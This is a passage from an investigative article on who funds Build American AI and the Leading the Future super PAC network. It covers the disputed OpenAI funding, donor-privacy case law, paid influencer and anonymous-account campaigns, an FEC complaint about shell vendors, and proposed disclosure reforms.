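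OpenAI was already under pressure from its staff over the super PAC. According to an employee who spoke to Transformer, workers at a tense meeting in May pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with it. On 1 June, OpenAI published a post stating that it "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations". It also said that no outside political group spoke for the company, and criticised some of the tactics used in AI lobbying. Some employees welcomed the post, and one said that colleagues could now show it to congressional staff.

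The post dealt mainly with control, but later replies to Transformer addressed funding. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said that neither it nor any affiliated super PAC or 501(c)(4) had ever received funding from OpenAI. OpenAI's spokeswoman also denied that the company or the Brockmans had given money to the nonprofit. If both statements are true, Leamer was wrong about OpenAI.

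Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. Reporters often describe the super PAC as backed by OpenAI because of Brockman's gift, although Brockman says he gave in a personal capacity. If so, Leamer meant that the network's main backers paid for his group through Leading the Future. The $500,000 donation fits this account. About half of the money the committee had raised by then came from the Brockmans, who had given their $25 million four weeks earlier. Some of their money may therefore have reached Build American AI even though they never donated to it, and the spokeswoman's statement would still be literally true.

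This explanation has two weaknesses. The recorded donation is far too small to have funded the group's work, so "LTF" in Leamer's message would have to mean the wider operation that Moffatt and Vlasto run, including any money they raise directly for the nonprofit. Leamer also spoke of "corporate funders" with a say, which is an odd term for someone making a personal gift.

But Leamer may not have known exactly who paid. He says the funders dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto, so he could have learned about them second-hand. OpenAI's denials are specific and public, and a false one would hurt the company if the donor list ever leaked. So it seems more likely than not that OpenAI itself gave nothing. The super PACs' filings support this, since they list no gift from the company, but outsiders have only the denials to go on for the nonprofit. The other three funders Leamer mentioned remain unidentified.

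### Filings still to come

Building the Future, the network's data centre super PAC, could provide the next clue. It reported no donations up to 30 September, but Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that it had spent $2.51 million supporting Darline Graham by 1 December. Someone must have provided that money or agreed to be paid later.

The super PAC's post-election report was due on 3 December and should cover its income up to 23 November. The tracker's figures of 1 December predate it. If Leading the Future PAC paid for the ads, the original donors are probably the people and companies in the table above. If Build American AI paid for them, the report will contain only the nonprofit's name. In the rival network, for example, Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports AI safety rules, gave almost $10 million to an affiliated super PAC between April and June 2026,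 Axios reported. The public knows of one large donor to that nonprofit, Anthropic, because the company announced its $20 million gift.

Build American AI's first Form 990 does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. If the group's first tax year ended in December 2025, the return will show whether it had about $20 million by then, and Schedule B should show whether the money came in a few very large gifts. The increase to $50 million in 2026 would appear only in the next return.

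## What do critics object to, and what is said in reply?

Critics object that the public cannot find out who funds Build American AI, and that some of its messages have hidden the group's involvement. Donor privacy is a serious argument for keeping donors' names secret, but it does not justify hiding the name of the group. Separately, a watchdog has complained to the FEC that the network's super PACs are concealing which firms they pay.

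### Hidden donors

The Campaign Legal Center argued in its September 2026 case study that AI companies and investors are spending so much on politics that they drown out everyone else. Brendan Fischer, one of the centre's directors, said in Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* that a few megadonors were pressing politicians in both parties to adopt the industry's agenda "regardless of what voters actually want". Sledge reported that Public Citizen, another watchdog, calls super PACs of this kind "corporate supremacist".

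These critics object mainly to the amount of money, so disclosure would not satisfy them. They object to Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million for the super PACs even though it is on the public record.

Critics also object to the secrecy, which applies mainly to the nonprofit. Citation Needed says that moving money through several committees and Build American AI "obscures the original source of the funds". This matters for issue ads as well as election ads. Suppose a legislator receives a thousand letters asking for a national AI standard. She might give them less weight if she knew that a single venture capital firm had paid for the ads that prompted them than if she knew that fifty software companies had shared the cost.

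The network's leaders have tended to defend their aims. According to the same Transformer article, Moffatt and Vlasto told the Wall Street Journal that "a vast force" was trying to slow down AI and keep American workers from benefiting. That might justify raising a lot of money, but it does not explain why the donors should be anonymous.

### The case for donor privacy

The best argument for anonymity comes from two Supreme Court decisions. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the state had demanded the civil rights organisation's membership lists. Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. The Court unanimously ruled that Alabama could not have the lists, because people afraid of exposure would stop joining, and that would infringe their freedom of association.

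In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, California's requirement that charities send its attorney general their Schedule Bs, which name their large donors. The state said it needed the forms to police fraud, but it rarely used them for that, and it had accidentally put many of the confidential forms online.

Build American AI's donors are probably much more powerful than the NAACP's members were in 1958, but wealth does not remove the danger of violence. In 2026 there were attacks on the property of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a donor to an unpopular AI campaign could reasonably worry about similar attacks.

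The Brockmans gave publicly, then retreated after OpenAI staff objected. Critics can call this accountability, while defenders of privacy can call it proof that disclosure discourages people from supporting lawful causes. But pressure from colleagues is much milder than what the NAACP's members faced, and courts have usually wanted evidence of probable threats, harassment or reprisals before exempting a group from election disclosure.

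Neither decision gives nonprofits a general right to hide their donors. *Bonta* requires a disclosure rule to be narrowly tailored to an important public interest. Election rules have often passed this kind of test. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the case that freed corporations to spend on elections, the Court also upheld donor disclosure by eight votes to one. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that supports stricter rules, quotes the Court's reasoning that disclosure helps voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages".

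The rulings also limit only what governments may demand, so they do not stop Build American AI from publishing its donor list. They would matter only if Congress tried to require disclosure.

### Paid influencers

In the spring of 2026, the marketing agency SM4 was recruiting social media influencers to spread Build American AI's message that China's progress in AI threatened Americans. It offered, for example, $5,000 for a TikTok video. The agency also approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers the influencer business, and she reported on the campaign in WIRED on 1 May.

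Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) reprints parts of her article. In a sample script, the influencer was to say "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US" and warn that China could get personal data about the influencer's children. According to a briefing document, the group had started with left-leaning women who post about family life and now wanted to reach left-leaning political commentators, business leaders and men who post about their lifestyles.

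Lorenz also found posts from an earlier stage of the campaign. Uche Madson, who makes videos about motherhood, told 412,000 Instagram followers that it was important to invest in American AI. Megan Linke, who posts about family and children's sports, made a similar video. Both labelled their posts as advertisements, but neither named the advertiser.

Tech Oversight, which advocates stricter regulation of technology companies, called the campaign deceptive. That seems fair, and the script is harder to defend than the incomplete labels, because it presents a paid message as something the speaker has just learned. In the campaign's defence, Linke and Madson did tell viewers that someone was paying. Other political groups hire influencers in much the same way, and FEC rules on naming an ad's sponsor would not normally apply to a post about AI policy that mentions no candidate.

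A caption reading "paid for by Build American AI" would have let viewers look up the group and find its links to Leading the Future without exposing any donor, so donor privacy is no defence here. The network also could not easily blame the agency, which told Lorenz that it reported directly to Vlasto, according to Transformer.

### Anonymous accounts and an AI-written news site

In June, Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies, linked Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X. One, "Doomers are dumb", attacked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer", seemed to be run by such a person. According to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, the "John Doomer" account posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911" and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage data centres'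 cooling systems. People tied to the network had blamed similar rhetoric for the attacks on Altman.

Transformer reported that Build American AI acknowledged an "outside vendor" was behind the accounts. That confirms the connection, but it leaves open whether anyone at the group had asked for the accounts or knew what they were posting. Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence* goes further than this evidence, since a "false flag" implies a deliberate plan to discredit the industry's critics. It also reports that Vlasto was among the few people amplifying the accounts' content. If so, he had seen some of it, but he may not have known who was writing it.

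The network had also blamed a vendor a few weeks earlier, over a news site called The Wire by Acutus. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) described how a "reporter" from the site, almost certainly a bot, had emailed loaded questions about an AI bill to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. Johnston ran the site's 94 articles through an AI detector, which classed 69 percent as entirely AI-written and 28 percent as partly AI-written. Several of the articles attacked critics of the AI industry.

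Johnston's evidence tying the site to Leading the Future was indirect. The president of a public relations firm had promoted the site's articles, and the firm listed Targeted Victory, Moffatt's consultancy, as a client. Leading the Future then replied that it had not known about the site, that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had stopped working with the vendor. This confirmed the connection Johnston had inferred, but not that the network created or controlled the site. Only about 15 percent of the articles concerned AI, and many others favoured industries such as pharmaceuticals and property, so the network may have been one of several beneficiaries.

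The vendor explanation could be true in both cases, because political groups often hire firms that hire other firms. Outsiders will struggle to check it, because Form 990 lists a nonprofit's largest direct contractors but not the subcontractors who might run an anonymous account. Even if the explanation is true, the network supervised its vendors badly.

### The 500,000 supporters

Build American AI calls the people on its supporter list "grassroots" advocates. Using Google and Meta data, Transformer found that by early March 2026 the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on ads to recruit them. If the first 500,000 supporters all came through those ads, the group spent $1.00 to $1.20 on each. The network's leaders later said the list had close to a million people.

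The ads asked people to leave their contact details to help the American AI industry "beat China" and to keep jobs in the United States. Some, such as one that said "Congress must act now", could have appealed to people who wanted stricter regulation. But the template letter on the group's website asked legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Someone could easily have signed up without realising that the group wanted to override state AI laws.

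Neither Build American AI nor Leading the Future addressed Transformer's questions about the campaign. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead the rival group Public First Action, called the list "vaporware". That is probably too harsh, since Transformer accepted that many of the supporters were real people and that such tactics are common in American politics. But typing an email address into a form takes a few seconds, so the list is weak evidence for the "broad public demand" that Leamer has claimed.

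### The complaint about the super PACs' payments

On 5 May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint against the super PACs American Mission and Think Big. The complaint concerns the companies they pay and would not reveal the nonprofit's donors even if it succeeded.

The Campaign Legal Center found that Think Big had paid Lantern Production Consultants about $6.5 million, or 96.8 percent of its spending, and that American Mission had paid Summit Ridge Media Group about $4.1 million, or 94.4 percent. Both vendors were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, and both gave a mail centre in Nevada as their address. Neither had a website or any known client outside the network. Yet the super PACs reported buying a wide range of services from them, including television ads, text messages and consulting, as well as polling and direct mail from Lantern.

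A political committee does not normally have to list its vendors' subcontractors. The FEC took this position in 1983, in an opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign. It relied on the campaign's media firm being a separate business that negotiated at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that none of this is true of Lantern and Summit Ridge, and that they merely pass money to the firms that do the work.

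The FEC has acted against such arrangements before. In 2002 it settled with Woody Jenkins, a former Senate candidate who had paid a phone-bank company through his media firm because the phone-bank company had links to the white supremacist David Duke.

The evidence against the network's super PACs is circumstantial but fairly strong. Lantern was formed two weeks after its only known client, and a new company with no public presence is unlikely to have done all that work itself. The complaint does not identify the firms that did it, or show who runs the two companies. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* speculates that consultants may have wanted to avoid publicity for opposing AI regulation, or for working with both parties.

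The super PACs could cite a similar case from 2022, in which three commissioners voted to dismiss a complaint against another committee. The commissioners thought a committee must name a subcontractor only when the vendor is merely a conduit. That reading would favour the super PACs if Lantern and Summit Ridge managed the advertising in any real sense.

The FEC has lacked a quorum since before the filing, so it has been unable to rule on the complaint. Greenwood expected the Senate to confirm the two pending nominees on 7 December 2026, which would give the agency exactly four members, two from each party. A single commissioner could then block enforcement. About a third of the waiting cases are close to the five-year limit for civil penalties, so the FEC may well take those first.

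The complaint mentions Build American AI as an affiliate of Leading the Future PAC but does not accuse it of breaking the law. It is hard to know whether anyone has filed a complaint about the nonprofit itself, because the FEC keeps its cases confidential until it closes them and the IRS does not reveal whether it has received a complaint about a particular group. The public would usually learn of such a complaint only if the person who filed it disclosed it.

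### The comparison with Public First Action

Public First Action, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, is also a 501(c)(4) and has the same right to keep its donors private. Its largest known donor, the AI company Anthropic, chose to announce its gifts, which totaled $40 million by November 2026, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

Those announcements let the public judge the group's message knowing who a major funder was. Transformer, for example, could point out that a group claiming to fight "Big Tech" had taken its only disclosed donation from a company then worth $380 billion. Reporters cannot confidently do the same for Build American AI because its main donors are unknown.

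But Anthropic's announcements disclose only its own donations. In April 2026, Public First Action said it had more than $50 million in cash, Axios reported. Anthropic had announced $20 million by then, so at least $30 million must have come from gifts that nobody had announced.

The group has also given $24.3 million to its three super PACs, by Koltai's figures. Sledge reported that Anthropic had barred the use of its money for elections. If that condition applies to all $40 million, the $24.3 million came from other donors, most of whom are not publicly named. Even if the group kept Anthropic's money separate, those gifts could have helped the super PACs indirectly by paying for other work and freeing unrestricted money for them.

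Public First Action is more open than Build American AI about who pays for its policy work, though only because one donor volunteered the information. The Leading the Future network has been more open about who funds its election spending. Its super PACs got nearly all their known money from named people and companies, while Public First Action gave large sums to its own super PACs.

### Which reforms would cover issue ads?

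The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure, stricter rules to keep outside spending independent of candidates, and eventually an end to unlimited election spending. Issue One, a reform group that works with both parties, asks Congress in *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* to make political advertisers name their donors before election day and to extend the rules for television ads to online ads.

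Congress has considered two bills along these lines, the DISCLOSE Act and the Honest Ads Act. The Brennan Center notes that the House has passed them several times, but neither has become law. The table compares the versions introduced in past Congresses with two other possible changes.

| Proposal | Would it cover an ad for preemption that names no candidate? | What would the public learn? |
|---|---|---|
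| DISCLOSE Act | No | Large donors to groups that spend on federal campaigns |
| Honest Ads Act | Yes, if the group bought the ad from a large online platform | The buyer and the price, but not the donors |
| A return to the IRS's old Schedule B rule | Yes, because it would apply to all of a 501(c)(4)'s large donors | Nothing, because only the IRS would see the names |
| A federal version of New York's lobbying law | Yes, if the ad asked people to contact Congress about a bill | Donors who paid for the lobbying |

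The DISCLOSE Act would probably affect Public First Action more than Build American AI, because Public First Action has given money to super PACs for election spending and Build American AI is not known to have done so. The bill would require nonprofits that make such transfers to name their large donors, except those who barred the use of their gifts for campaigns. It would still stop Leading the Future from hiding donors by moving its election money into Build American AI.

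The Honest Ads Act would cover much of Build American AI's online advertising because it applies to ads about national legislative issues. But it would do little about the influencer campaign, in which an agency paid people directly instead of buying ads from TikTok or Instagram.

Only a lobbying law like New York's would tell the public who paid for ads about preemption, and it would face more opposition. In 2007 the Senate removed from an ethics bill a milder provision on paid campaigns urging people to write to Congress. Courts might also reject such a law. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure by lobbyists in *United States v. Harriss* (1954), but in 2019 a federal judge struck down a separate New York law that made 501(c)(4)s name their donors if they spent more than $10,000 a year on public messages about officials' positions on legislation. A federal law would have a better chance if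 it covered only ads asking people to contact Congress about a particular bill and required naming only the donors who paid for those ads.
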